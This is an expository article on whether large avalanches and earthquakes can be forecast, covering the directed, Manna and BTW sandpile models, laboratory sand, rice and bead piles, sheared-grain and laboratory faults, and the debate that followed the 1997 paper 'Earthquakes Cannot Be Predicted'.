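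A large enough grid has many regions that hardly affect each other. An avalanche in one region leaves the others as full as before, so the sequence of avalanches across the whole grid looks almost random. This suggests watching only one region. Shah tested the idea on a directed sandpile, a model simple enough for exact calculation.

Grains in a directed sandpile move only downwards. The computer adds each grain to the top row, and a site that holds two grains topples and sends one to each of the two sites diagonally below it. The left and right sides of the grid join up, so grains leave only at the bottom row. No site topples more than once in an avalanche.

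Shah's rule switches the alarm off for a fixed period after each large avalanche, then on until the next one. On whole grids of 90 to 160 rows, the rule caught only about one percentage point more of the large avalanches than random alarms would have. Shah then watched the grains leaving through a strip of the bottom row about as wide as a large avalanche, or roughly √*L* sites for a grid of *L* rows. The forecasts became much better, and they were equally good with 144, 256 and 400 rows. An avalanche drains the strip it passes through however large the rest of the grid is, so this advantage persists in the large-system limit.

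The rule is better at identifying the period after a large avalanche when another is unlikely than at warning of the next one. Once that period ends, the alarm stays on. The most extreme outflows were the hardest to forecast this way because the gaps between them vary so much, and the alarm has to stay on through the long gaps.

### The Manna model and the density of grains

The time since the last large avalanche is only an indirect sign of how full the grid is. A computer can also count the grains directly, and forecasts based on this count have worked best in the Manna model, which S. S. Manna introduced in 1991. When a site holds at least two grains, it topples and two grains move to neighbours. Each grain's destination is chosen at random, so both may go to the same neighbour. Between avalanches every site holds one grain or none, so the density of grains is the fraction of occupied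 sites.

The Manna model is more random than the BTW model. Each toppling involves new random choices, so even someone who knew the whole grid and where the next grain would land could only give odds for the size of the avalanche.

Density affects those odds directly. A moving grain stops if it lands on an empty site, but if it lands on an occupied site, that site topples and sets two grains moving. Each toppling therefore causes more topplings when the grid is fuller.

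Pradhan and Chakrabarti, in *Precursors and prediction of catastrophic avalanches*, measured the effect in piles that were still filling up. They stopped adding grains at a chosen density, then dropped just enough on a central site to make it topple, and counted the topplings that followed. The number grew as the inverse square of the gap between the pile's density and the critical density, so a pile with half the gap had four times as many topplings, and the farthest was twice as far from the central site. Extrapolating from these small responses, they estimated the critical density as 0.72 grains per site in the Manna model and 2.13 in the BTW model, close to the values at which the piles settle.

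These measurements fit an explanation of self-organised criticality that Dickman, Muñoz, Vespignani and Zapperi proposed about a decade after the first sandpile model. They held that slow loading pushes density towards the critical value of an ordinary phase transition, between piles where toppling dies out and piles where it can go on for ever. If so, a large driven pile should settle at the critical density of an endless pile that neither gains nor loses grains. Hoffman, Johnson and Junge first proved this for any model in *The density conjecture for activated random walk* (2024). They used a one-dimensional relative of the Manna model in which particles wander until they become inactive. *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* (2024) adds that the density on a line rises linearly to the critical value and then stays there. *Stochastic Sandpiles with Uniform Toppling Rule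 on the Line* (2026) reports that physicists expect this model and the stochastic sandpile to have the same critical behaviour.

On a finite grid, the density fluctuates slightly around its average. Shapoval, Savostianova and Shnirman (2022), in *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model*, found that extreme avalanches follow periods of above-average density, when the whole grid is overloaded and the load has gathered in clusters. On a grid with sides of 128 sites, an alarm based on density alone gave an AUC of 0.946. Their test covered only 131 extreme avalanches. Orzechowski and colleagues repeated it with ten times as many and got an AUC of about 0.97.

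An avalanche counts as "extreme" here if it has more than 0.353 × *L*^2.75 topplings on a grid of side *L*, or about 220,000 when *L* is 128. That grid has only 16,384 sites, so even the smallest extreme avalanche topples each site about 13 times on average.

The forecast also depends on small differences in the number of grains. The best alarm threshold was a density of 0.7099, or about 11,631 grains. The emptiest of the 566,950 configurations that Orzechowski and colleagues stored for training held 11,464 grains, 167 fewer. A 1 per cent error in measuring the load would be about 116 grains, most of that difference. The computer counts grains exactly, but nobody can measure the stress on a fault nearly as accurately.

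### Equal numbers of grains, different readiness

Orzechowski and colleagues wanted to know whether the arrangement of the grains matters or only their number. Giving a neural network the whole grid does not answer this, because the network can score well just by counting grains.

They therefore removed grains at random from every stored grid until all had the same number, which took away about 1 per cent of the grains on the largest grids and about 7 per cent on the smallest. Density alone now gave an AUC of 0.5, since every grid had the same density. A network trained on the thinned grids still reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.87, so the arrangement of the grains does carry information. When they scattered the grains at random before training, the network did no better than guessing.

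Thinned grids still hold some information about their original number of grains, because fuller grids lose more. A second check therefore compared grids that preceded extreme avalanches with quiet grids only when both had started with the same number of grains. The network's AUC rose to between 0.89 and 0.93.

Most of this information comes from a contrast between the centre of the grid and its edges. To measure it, Orzechowski and colleagues weighted each column by a cosine that is positive near the left and right edges and negative in the middle. They added up the weights of the occupied sites, did the same for the rows, and called the results *a*₂₀ and *a*₀₂. The combined measure for a grid of side *L* and density *q* is

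*R*₂ = (*a*₂₀² + *a*₀₂²) / (*L*² *q*(1 − *q*))

*R*₂ is the share of the grid's total unevenness that comes from a contrast between centre and edge. On a four-by-four grid, *a*₂₀ is the number of grains in the two outer columns minus the number in the two inner ones, divided by 4. If eight grains form a chequerboard, the outer and inner columns hold four each, as do the outer and inner rows, so *R*₂ is 0. A second grid also has eight grains, but they are concentrated in the middle, with one on each of the four central sites and one on each side of the grid, away from the corners. The inner columns then hold six grains and the outer ones two, and the same is true of the rows, so *a*₂₀ and *a*₀₂ both equal −1 and *R*₂ is 2/4, or 0.5.

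The centre is usually the heavier part because grains escape at the edge. Before an extreme avalanche the contrast was stronger, by a factor of 1.85 on the smallest grid and 1.45 on the largest. Among grids with equal numbers of grains, *R*₂ alone gave an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97. It also improved the forecasts when Orzechowski and colleagues combined it with density on the original grids:

| Side of grid | AUC, density alone | AUC, density and contrast | Error, density alone | Error, density and contrast | Error, network that sees every site |
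|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
| 64 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.191 | 0.075 | 0.066 |
| 128 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.170 | 0.059 | 0.061 |

Each error is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate. On the largest grid, a forecast from two numbers did as well as a network with access to all 16,384 sites. The network was somewhat overfitted, so a better one might do better. The network could still partly separate grids with similar values of *R*₂, so it also used some structure that *R*₂ does not capture.

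Orzechowski and colleagues hypothesise that an avalanche in an overloaded centre grows larger because its grains have farther to travel before they can leave the grid. If so, the contrast matters because of the edge and may have little to do with criticality itself. They propose testing this on a grid without edges, where grains disappear at random places and no site is the centre.

The important point for Bak's argument is that the forecast needs very little information. The global information that he and Chen asked for is only two numbers here, though both must be accurate.

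### How often an alarm is right

Even with an AUC of 0.996, almost every alarm is false, because only one grain in 382,000 sets off an extreme avalanche on the grid of side 128. Assume again that the summed error, which Orzechowski and colleagues cut to 0.059 by adding the contrast, divides equally between misses and false alarms:

- Extremes caught: 0.9705 × 1,309 ≈ 1,270
- False alarms: 0.0295 × 500 million ≈ 14.75 million
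- Alarmed grains for each extreme caught: 14.75 million / 1,270 ≈ 11,600

Roughly one alarmed grain in 12,000 sets off an extreme avalanche, which is about 33 times the overall rate and about three times the rate for an alarm based on density alone. This estimate assumes that the 0.059 is split equally between false alarms and missed avalanches. If false alarms accounted for all of it, the figure would be one in 22,500. If they accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.059, it would be one in 4,000.

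The same calculation for the other grids gives a surprising result:

| Side of grid | Grains per extreme avalanche | Alarmed grains per extreme caught | Alarmed grains per extreme caught, divided by number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62,000 | 3,900 | 3.8 |
| 64 | 182,000 | 7,100 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 382,000 | 11,600 | 0.7 |

A single alarm is less likely to be right on the largest grid, even though the AUC is highest there, because extreme avalanches are rarer. But one grain adds much less load per site to a large grid than to a small one. The last column therefore measures time in grains per site, which is closer to how a fault loads, since stress builds along its whole length at once. Measured this way, the forecasts improve as the grid grows.

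On the largest grid, alerts would be active about 3 per cent of the time and would cover about 97 per cent of the extreme avalanches. These two percentages do not identify which grain within an alert will start the avalanche.

Waiting times would be much less useful here. The gaps between extreme avalanches varied about as much as the gaps between purely random events, and after 50,000 grains the density was unrelated to its earlier value. So the grid recovers from an extreme avalanche long before the next one is due, and after that a forecaster needs to know its current load.

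### Whether the forecasts survive on larger grids

Bak's theory concerns large systems, and a warning sign that works on a grid of 128 by 128 sites might work less well on a bigger one. Density fluctuates less as the grid grows, so it stays useful for forecasting only if avalanches respond to correspondingly smaller changes in it.

In the directed sandpile they do not, and Shah's calculation shows why. The left and right edges of an avalanche each wander at random as it moves down the grid, and the avalanche ends when they meet. If the density exceeds its average by a fraction *ε*, the edges also tend to drift apart. Over *L* rows, this drift is proportional to *εL*, while random wandering moves the edges by about √*L*. The drift therefore matters only if *ε* is at least about 1/√*L*.

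The actual fluctuations are smaller than that. In this model each site is independently occupied or empty with equal chance, so the density of *N* sites fluctuates by about 1/√*N*. A grid of *L* rows whose width is proportional to √*L* has about *L*^(3/2) sites, so its density typically fluctuates by about *L*^(−3/4). With 10,000 rows, this is about 0.001, but the density would have to vary by about 0.01 to make much difference.

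A density alarm catches a larger share of large avalanches than chance would, but the difference falls as *L*^(−1/4), where *L* is the number of rows in the grid. It halves when the grid has 16 times as many rows, and tends to zero in the large-system limit. For a grid 4√*L* wide and an alarm that is on half the time, Shah's formula gives a catch of about 58 per cent of the avalanches that reach at least halfway down when there are 100 rows, and 52.5 per cent when there are 10,000. Chance would give 50 per cent.

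In the Manna model, by contrast, Shapoval and colleagues found in 2022 that the forecasting error follows the same straight-line rule on different grids when avalanche size is measured relative to a power of the grid size. Avalanches that are equally extreme for their grids should therefore be about equally predictable, whatever the grid size. Orzechowski and colleagues' results are consistent with this, with the error falling slightly as the grid's side grew from 32 to 128, but they caution that a fourfold range is too narrow to establish what happens in the limit of very large grids.

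Forecasts can become almost perfect as the grid grows, but only for avalanches that almost never happen. Shah reports that the summed error in the Manna model tends to zero for avalanches whose size grows faster than *L*^2.75, where *L* is the side of the grid. If their size grows as *L*^*D*′, their probability falls roughly as exp(−*L*^(*b*(*D*′ − 2.75))), where *b* is a positive constant. If *b* were 1 and *D*′ were 3.25, this factor would be about one in 80,000 for a side of 128 and one in 80 trillion for a side of 1,024. Shah concludes that such high predictability is "not really useful in practice".

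The prospects for forecasting large avalanches are poorer in the BTW model. In 2024, Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman compared it with the Manna model, using a weighted sum of past avalanche sizes to detect unusually quiet periods. Shah reports that this method worked for sufficiently large avalanches in the Manna model, in the large-system limit, but apparently not in the BTW model. This counts against the suspicion that randomness makes a model unpredictable, since the Manna model is more random than the BTW model.

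It is less clear why the two models differ. Tadić, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024), in *Self-organised dynamics beyond scaling of avalanches*, found that the load rises and falls in irregular cycles in both. They also point out that a single rescaling fits the whole range of Manna avalanche sizes on different grids but does not fit the largest BTW avalanches, so it is harder to say which BTW avalanches on two grids are equally extreme. Density may also be a slightly worse guide in the BTW model. *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* cites evidence that the density of a two-dimensional BTW pile first reaches the critical value and then slowly drifts to a value that differs in the fourth decimal place.

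Even if past avalanches do not allow a forecast, other properties of the BTW grid might. In *Predictability and Scaling in a BTW Sandpile on a Self-similar Lattice*, Shapoval, Savostianova and Shnirman (2021) changed the shape of the grid and could then forecast large avalanches from the moment when the total load crossed a critical level.

### Beyond the end of the power law

Nearly all the predictable avalanches in the Manna model are too large to fall within the power law's range. On the grid of side 128, Orzechowski and colleagues fitted the power law to avalanches of up to about 62,000 topplings, while their extremes began at 220,000. The forecast error falls steadily as the target size rises. An alarm based on density has an error of 0.17 for the extremes, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing. By their straight-line rule, the error would be above 0.6 if the target included every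 avalanche above 62,000 topplings.

An avalanche within the power-law range is small compared with the largest the grid can produce. It needs only one well-filled region, and a critical grid nearly always has at least one. Whether the next grain sets off such an avalanche depends on where it lands and on the nearby sites, so the total load is of little use in forecasting it. An avalanche beyond that range has to continue after it reaches the edges and starts losing grains, which requires an unusually high load across the whole grid.

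Tadić and colleagues produced this overload on purpose by dropping extra grains while avalanches were still running. Above a certain rate, the grid was often overloaded and the power law broke down, with a surplus of abnormally large avalanches beyond it.

A defender of Bak could fairly say that these extremes come from the edge of the grid, and that his claim was about the range in which size has no natural scale. Within that range, the simulations mostly support him. But every real system has limits, and they are most likely to affect its largest events. In the Manna model, the state before such events is measurably different from usual.

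Extreme avalanches also account for only roughly a thousandth of all topplings, or less. Each grain in the Manna model wanders at random until it leaves the grid. On a grid of side 128 this takes about 2,400 steps on average, and each toppling moves two grains, so avalanches average about 1,200 topplings. An extreme avalanche has 220,000 topplings or somewhat more, but occurs only once in 382,000 grains, so it adds less than one toppling to that average. Great earthquakes, in contrast, account for most of the movement of the plates. Most topplings in the pile occur in smaller avalanches, and density is a much poorer guide to those.

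All of these forecasts assess how ready the pile is for a large avalanche before the next grain lands. The simulations don't show how far an avalanche already under way will grow. On that question, Bou-Rabee cites De Menech and Stella's 2000 finding that the sizes of successive waves within a BTW avalanche are correlated, so the size of one wave gives some information about the size of the next.

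## Laboratory piles and laboratory earthquakes

The BTW rule leaves out the weight, inertia and friction of real grains. Experimenters began testing real piles within two years of the theory's publication, with mixed results.

### Sand

In 1989 Jaeger, Liu and Nagel slowly tilted a semicircular drum of sand and measured what flowed over the edge. The drum had a radius of 5 cm and the grains were about half a millimetre across. Large avalanches came at fairly regular intervals, and their sizes did not follow a power law. They attributed this to a difference between two angles: a slope can stand at a steeper angle than the one at which sliding sand comes to rest. The sand builds up to the steeper angle, slides back to the gentler one and starts again.

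A year later Held and colleagues built conical piles on a disk one grain at a time, pausing whenever an avalanche started. Avalanche sizes followed a power law in piles less than about 50 grains across, but piles about 100 grains across produced large avalanches periodically. *A sandpile experiment and its implications for self-organized criticality and characteristic earthquake* (Yoshioka, 2003) describes this experiment and the earlier one.

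Yoshioka found the same change by dropping beach sand slowly onto disks 2 to 8 cm wide on a balance. Grains of 0.5 to 1 mm gave a power law on the smaller disks, but on the 8 cm disk large, nearly periodic avalanches appeared as well. With grains half that size, the change came at about 5 cm, and only the large avalanches remained on the 8 cm disk. In both cases the behaviour changed when the disk's radius was about 50 grain diameters.

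Physicists at the University of Chicago had explained this by the gap between the two angles, which is typically a few degrees. On a short slope, a single extra grain steepens the pile by more than that, so the slope cannot store load. If the gap is two degrees, a slope can store load once it is about 30 grains long. Yoshioka objected that whether a grain moves should depend on its neighbours and not on the length of the slope below it, and suspected that forces are distributed differently inside larger piles. Under either explanation, the result is hard to reconcile with Bak's theory, because criticality should become clearer as a system grows, but in sand it disappears.

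Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from what each group counted. In *Avalanche statistics of sand heaps*, Buchholtz and Pöschel (1996) simulated the motion of about 930 irregular grains and measured the same avalanches in two ways. Sizes inferred from the change in slope followed a power law up to about 2 grams, but sizes measured by the mass that left the table did not, because many avalanches stopped before reaching the edge. Jaeger, Liu and Nagel had counted only the sand that left, which could hide a power law among small avalanches but would not obviously make the large ones regular.

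### Rice

The best evidence for SOC in a real pile comes from rice. In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), Frette and colleagues reported self-organised critical behaviour with elongated grains but not with rounder ones. Long grains slide and quickly stop, while rounder grains can roll, gather speed and continue past places where the BTW rule would have stopped them. Frette and colleagues concluded that SOC is less universal than Bak had supposed and depends on how the grains lose energy.

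Aegerter and two colleagues later tested a rice pile more strictly by studying avalanches across its whole surface. The cut-off in avalanche size grew roughly as the square of the pile's length, as it should if the pile's size sets the limit. The frequency of avalanches fell as size to the power −1.21, so an avalanche ten times larger was about 16 times rarer.

*Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* compares rice with lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Three of the four seemed to have power-law avalanches "at superficial inspection", but only rice passed closer tests, so a pile that is not critical can easily show a rough power law.

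Beads can also produce a power law under the right conditions. In *Avalanches on a Conical Bead Pile*, Lehman, Baker and colleagues (2012) got one with an exponent of −1.5 by dropping beads slowly from a small height. They found two settings that could bring the pile to a critical point, and argued that this contradicts the "self-organised" part of the theory. Watkins and colleagues think that expecting real sand to obey the sandpile model takes its name too literally. They agree that rice did much better, but think there is little solid evidence of SOC outside computer models.

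### A pile of steel beads

Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, tried to forecast avalanches from the arrangement of the grains, which none of the experiments above attempted. They used a pile thin enough for a camera to record every bead. They glued a 60 cm row of 4 mm steel beads, with random gaps, between two vertical glass plates 4.5 mm apart. They then dropped identical beads one at a time onto the centre from 28 cm above the base. The ends were open so that beads could leave, and the pile held 3,315 beads on average.

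After each drop, the experimenters waited a few seconds for the pile to settle and photographed it. A computer found the centre of every bead. It counted a bead as moved if no bead in the next photograph had its centre within a seventh of a bead's diameter of the old position. The avalanche's size was the number of beads that moved, including any that fell off. One run took more than 310 hours and 55,000 drops. Avalanche sizes spanned about three powers of ten and followed a power law with an exponent of −1.6 over most of that range.

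Avalanches of more than 100 beads counted as large, and those of more than 316 as extra-large. The record of past avalanches was almost no help in predicting either. Large avalanches came 26 drops apart on average, at nearly random intervals, and activity just before them rose too weakly to be useful.

The arrangement of the beads was more informative. Ramos and colleagues divided the picture into cells, each containing the points closer to one bead than to any other. For a cell with perimeter *C* and area *S*, the shape factor is

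ζ = *C*² / (4π*S*)

ζ is 1 for a circle, 1.103 for a regular hexagon and 1.273 for a square. Beads packed as tightly as possible have six neighbours each and therefore hexagonal cells, so a higher average ζ means a more disordered pile.

On average, disorder rose from about 50 drops before a large avalanche until the avalanche happened. The increase was greatest in the parts of the pile where large avalanches usually occurred. The avalanche left the pile with an intermediate level of disorder, and after a period of aftershocks the pile slowly became more orderly. These are averages over many avalanches, and they do not show that disorder rose steadily before each one. If large avalanches come at random about every 26 drops, roughly six in seven of the 50-drop periods before a large avalanche contain another large avalanche.

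Ramos and colleagues turned this into a simple alarm, which was on whenever the pile was more disordered than it had been 50 drops earlier. The alarm was on 51 per cent of the time and covered 62 per cent of the large avalanches and 64 per cent of the extra-large ones. Random alarms would have covered 51 per cent of each, so the gains were 11 and 13 percentage points.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The catch rate for large avalanches varied by about 4 points between ten stretches of the run, which makes the average uncertain by only a little over 1 point. But the gain does little to help anyone decide when to act:

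| Chance that the next drop sets off | Overall | Alarm on | Alarm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large avalanche | 1 in 26 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 34 |
| An extra-large avalanche | 1 in 132 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 180 |

For large avalanches, the miss rate and false-alarm rate added up to about 0.89, compared with 1 for guessing. Adding a second alarm for the 12 drops after each large avalanche, when aftershocks are likely, raised the share of large avalanches caught to 65 per cent, with alarms on half the time.

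Readers cannot interpret the success rates of 62 and 64 per cent without knowing that the alarm was on 51 per cent of the time. Sindh Today's *Bead experiment suggests avalanches’ size can be predicted* (2009) reported that the team could forecast extra-large avalanches with "64 per cent accuracy". A reader could easily take this to mean that 64 per cent of the alarms were right, when only about 1 per cent were. Ramos (2011), in *Scale Invariant Avalanches*, also gave the two success rates without saying how long the alarm had been on.

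The group tried again with machine learning in *OFC-like Behavior in Experimental Granular Piles* (Duplat, Douin and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed the original run and made a second one after etching the beads in acid, which raised their friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4. They gave a program built from decision trees nine measurements of the pile, including its height, its disorder and their changes over the last 100 drops. On test sets with equal numbers of large and small avalanches, the program classified 59.8 per cent of avalanches correctly for the smooth beads and 55.9 per cent for the rough ones, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

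If the prediction errors for smooth beads are split equally between the two kinds of avalanche, an alarm raises the odds of a large one by about half. When one avalanche in 26 is large, about one alarm in 18 would be right. Duplat and colleagues call reliable prediction "practically impossible" at the real frequencies of avalanches. Better tools had improved the forecast only slightly in seventeen years, although measurements nobody has yet tried, such as the forces between beads, might improve it more.

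### Whether the bead pile is critical

Ramos concludes more broadly from the bead pile that systems with power-law avalanches need not be critical, and so need not be unpredictable. The argument begins with the power law's exponent, which affects the average avalanche size. Suppose the largest possible avalanche has a size of one billion. If frequency falls as size to the power −1, the average avalanche has a size of about 48 million, so a small push produces on average a response comparable to the whole system. If the exponent is −2, the average size is about 21.

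Ramos considers only the first kind of system critical. He puts the critical exponent for slowly loaded systems at about −1.27 in two dimensions and −1.5 at the steepest. The exponents for the bead pile (−1.6) and for earthquakes (about −1.7 when measured by energy) are both steeper than that limit. He attributes the difference to energy lost through friction, which the BTW model ignores.

On this view, a large event can happen only when the system comes close to criticality, which it does only occasionally. Ramos found signs of this in a version of the OFC earthquake model on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The loads on different sites were related over an average distance of 14 sites, but over 36 sites shortly before a large event and 7 shortly after. *Dynamical confinement creates quasi-critical scale-free dynamics* (2026), by the same group, describes a mechanism in which past avalanches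 leave traces in the grid that confine later ones. A system-wide avalanche becomes possible only when the grid has evolved out of that pattern.

Part of this dispute is about what "critical" means. Pepke and Carlson call a system critical if its size sets the cut-off. Duplat and colleagues report that the cut-off was about a quarter of the beads in both of their piles, which would support criticality. But the piles held 3,430 and 3,919 beads on average, and such a small difference is a poor test of how the cut-off depends on size. Watkins and colleagues agree with Ramos that a power law does not prove criticality, and they want direct evidence that distant parts of the system are correlated.

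The exponents are also hard to compare. Duplat and colleagues concede that their count of moved beads differs from the number of failures in a model. The rice exponent, −1.21, would pass Ramos's test, though the rice experiment also used its own measure of size.

The weakest step in Duplat and colleagues' argument is taking better-than-chance forecasts as a "clear indication" that the pile is not permanently critical. Watkins and colleagues consider the Manna model the clearest example of SOC, yet its extreme avalanches are far easier to forecast than anything in the bead pile. Ramos made the same point in a conference abstract, *Scale invariant avalanches*, writing that critical systems are "not necessarily unpredictable". His theory also implies that a pile with a steeper exponent should be easier to forecast, but the program did slightly worse on the rough beads, which had an exponent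 of −1.83, than on the smooth ones, which had an exponent of −1.58.

However the bead pile is classified, its large avalanches were mostly within the power-law range, whereas the predictable avalanches in the Manna model were too large to fall within it. Bak's claim that any small avalanche could equally well become a large one is therefore slightly wrong for this pile, even within that range.

### Sheared grains and regular slip

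Experimenters can imitate a slipping fault by shearing a layer of grains. In *Earthquake behaviour and large-event predictability in a sheared granular stick-slip system*, Dalton and Corcoran (2002) rested a ring-shaped plate on grains in a circular channel and turned the plate with a motor connected to it by a spring. The plate stuck while the spring wound up, then slipped.

Depending on how they set up the apparatus, it behaved in one of three ways. In the critical state, the energies of the slips followed a power law like that of earthquakes. In the subcritical state large slips were rarer, and in the supercritical state they recurred fairly regularly, about 200 seconds apart. Dalton and Corcoran raised an alarm whenever the plate had been quiet for a set time, which was 20, 40 or 100 seconds in the main run for each state. Their success rate is the number of correct alarms divided by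 the total of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events:

| State | Success rate | Alarms that were false | Large slips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | 23% | 64% | 61% |
| Critical, four runs | about 16% | about 80% | about 44% |
| Critical, three runs | about 47% | about 48% | about 19% |
| Supercritical | 99% | 1% | 0% |

These figures probably make the alarms look better than they are, since Dalton and Corcoran appear to have chosen the quiet times from the same records they used to score the alarms. The contrast is still large. The supercritical run had 142 large slips and 144 quiet periods of at least 100 seconds, and every large slip followed one of these periods. Dalton and Corcoran suspect that the critical runs with better forecasts were closer to the supercritical state.

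Even in the critical state, the length of a quiet spell only weakly predicted the size of the next slip. The correlation was 0.40, so length accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in size.

Regular slip is easier to forecast for two reasons. If large slips recur about every 200 seconds, the time since the last one indicates how soon the next is due, which it would not if they came at random. And if large slips are all of similar size, a forecaster who predicts when one will happen also knows roughly how large it will be. If sizes follow a power law, the forecaster must also work out which of many small slips will keep growing.

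The best-known machine-learning forecasts in this field concern regular slips. In 2017 Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues sheared layers of granular material like that found in faults and recorded the faint sounds it made. They trained a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, to estimate the time left before the next slip from a short stretch of sound. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in that time, while a forecast using only the average interval between slips accounted for about 30 per cent.

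The sound changed as failure approached, so the program did not need to know when the last slip had happened. The program learned that pattern from earlier cycles on the same apparatus, and the method works as long as the next cycle resembles them. In 2019 the laboratory's researchers put similar data on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and more than 4,500 teams competed to predict the time to failure. Later work has used deep neural networks, and in 2022 Laura Laurenti and colleagues used them to forecast both the stress on a laboratory fault and the time to failure.

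These forecasts are strong evidence that a fault can continuously give off signs of how close it is to slipping. They do not directly contradict Bak, because he was writing about systems with events of every size, and these forecasts predict when a slip will come. The laboratory faults are more like Yoshioka's large sand piles than the rice piles.

### How far a laboratory earthquake will grow

All of these forecasts are made before an event begins. Two recent experiments tested whether the start of a rupture indicates its final size, a question that seismologists also study in natural earthquakes.

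In *Under what circumstances is the final size of a laboratory earthquake predictable* (2025), Morad, Gvirtzman and colleagues controlled the energy stored along a laboratory fault before it slipped and the obstacles in the rupture's path. They filmed each rupture with high-speed cameras and recorded its waves with sensors, so they could check that the seismic records gave the correct size and maximum growth rate. They then compared the ground velocity at the start of the P-wave, the first seismic wave to arrive, with the rupture's final size.

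Larger ruptures accelerated faster from the start, so the first part of the P-wave was a useful guide to final size. Morad and colleagues attribute this to the elastic energy stored before the rupture started, since more energy makes a rupture faster and larger. The link held even when they placed barriers along the fault. It was weaker for ruptures that ran past the place where an earlier one had stopped, probably because the earlier rupture had left the stress uneven.

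This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that large and small ruptures must start alike. The energy near the starting point was a good indicator of the energy farther along, so the final size did not depend only on scattered details far from the start. This relationship is most likely to hold when the load is fairly even, and less likely on real faults, where earlier earthquakes have stopped in many places and left the load uneven.

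Pardo, Corbi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Earthquake magnitude be predicted at rupture onset?*, used a more varied fault and found a much weaker link. Their apparatus imitates a subduction zone, where one plate slides under another. A foam-rubber wedge 145 cm long and 90 cm wide rests on a sloping plate, with a 1 cm layer of grains between them. A conveyor belt drags the base at a tenth of a millimetre per second. Eleven accelerometers on the surface take 1,000 readings a second, and a camera measures how far the surface finally moves.

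The researchers built 21 versions of the fault, with sticky patches and barriers of different sizes, and recorded thousands of events. For each event, they compared the seismic moment released in various early time windows with the final total. In their preliminary analysis R² was below 0.2, so early growth accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in final size. Even at 0.2, a straight-line forecast would reduce the typical error by only about 11 per cent. Some correlation would be expected even if Bak's account is right, because the final total includes the moment already released.

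The two results are compatible because Morad and colleagues measured velocity at the very start of rupture, on a fault whose stored energy they had set, while Pardo and colleagues measured accumulated moment on faults with built-in patches and barriers. A fair test would apply both measures to the same ruptures and vary only how unevenly the fault is loaded. If uneven stress is what makes the final size hard to forecast, the forecasts should get steadily worse as the stress becomes more uneven.

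## The dispute over whether earthquakes can be predicted

Laboratory faults can show signs that they are about to slip. Seismologists have looked for similar signs in the Earth for more than a century, and were most hopeful in the 1970s. Japan doubled the budget of its prediction programme in 1974. Three years later the US Congress created a national earthquake programme that included prediction, as the seismologist Christopher Scholz recounts on the website of the US Geological Survey (USGS). By the 1990s many seismologists thought the search had failed, and Bak's theory could explain why.

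### The London meeting and the 1997 paper

In November 1996 the Royal Astronomical Society and the Joint Association for Geophysics held a two-day meeting in London to assess schemes for predicting earthquakes. Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia then wrote *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* for the journal *Science*. They reported a consensus at the meeting that the Earth is in a state of self-organised criticality and that individual earthquakes are "probably inherently unpredictable".

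Their paper combines an argument from theory, an argument from the record of failed predictions and an argument about the odds of future success.

Geller and colleagues used Bak's theoretical argument but added a condition. They held that large earthquakes would be predictable only if they were unusual events that came from specific physical states, and that this is not the case in a critical crust. They also said that even someone who could measure all the necessary details would have no theory for turning them into a prediction.

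The argument from the record is that researchers had claimed thousands of precursors, including changes in groundwater, electrical signals and strange animal behaviour, but generally only after the earthquake. The alleged signs varied widely between earthquakes and often appeared in only one place. Researchers had no objective definition of an anomaly.

The argument about odds is that each failed attempt makes success less likely the next time. Geller and colleagues gave no figures, but Bayes' rule shows how the reasoning works. Suppose we start with even odds that a usable precursor exists, and that a decade of research would find it, if it exists, with probability *p*. After ten decades without success:

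Pr(precursor exists) = (1 − *p*)¹⁰ / [(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 1]

The chance that a precursor exists falls from 50 to about 10 per cent if *p* is 20 per cent, but only to 45 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that no precursor exists if the searches were unlikely to find one.

Richard Aceves and Stephen Park, of the University of California, Riverside, raised this objection in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, an exchange that Science printed in October 1997. They argued that a hundred years of failure was little evidence against geophysical methods of prediction, which were only a few decades old and quite different from earlier methods. But in a 2022 interview, the Caltech Heritage Project's *Robert J. Geller (BS '73, PhD '77), Seismologist*, Geller pointed out that instruments and basic knowledge had improved enormously over 140 years without any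 progress towards prediction. That makes a large, easily detected precursor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a faint one that only future instruments could pick up.

### The record of predictions

The most famous claim of success concerns the magnitude 7.3 earthquake that struck Haicheng, in north-eastern China, on 4 February 1975. Chinese seismologists said they had predicted it and that very few people had died, but an official Chinese publication of 1988 gave 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. Geller and colleagues thought this difference cast doubt on the whole claim, especially since it was made during the Cultural Revolution, when a visiting American delegation found that belief in earthquake prediction had become a test of political loyalty.

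An evacuation at Haicheng could have saved many lives even if 1,328 people died, because more than a million people lived near the epicentre. It is harder to establish why people left their homes. A swarm of small earthquakes, many strong enough to feel, began more than 24 hours before the main shock and may have driven some residents outdoors without any official warning. Chinese seismologists could not repeat whatever success they had at Haicheng. Nobody predicted the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, which killed at least 240,000 people.

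In 1985, two seismologists predicted that an earthquake would soon strike Parkfield, a small California town on the San Andreas Fault. They assumed that similar earthquakes recurred there at fairly regular intervals. The predicted earthquake had not come by 1997, and Geller and colleagues counted the prediction as a failure. In 2004, the USGS's *Predicting an Earthquake* still listed the Parkfield experiment as the agency's only continuing research on prediction. The earthquake came later that year (*GPS source solution of the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, 2014).

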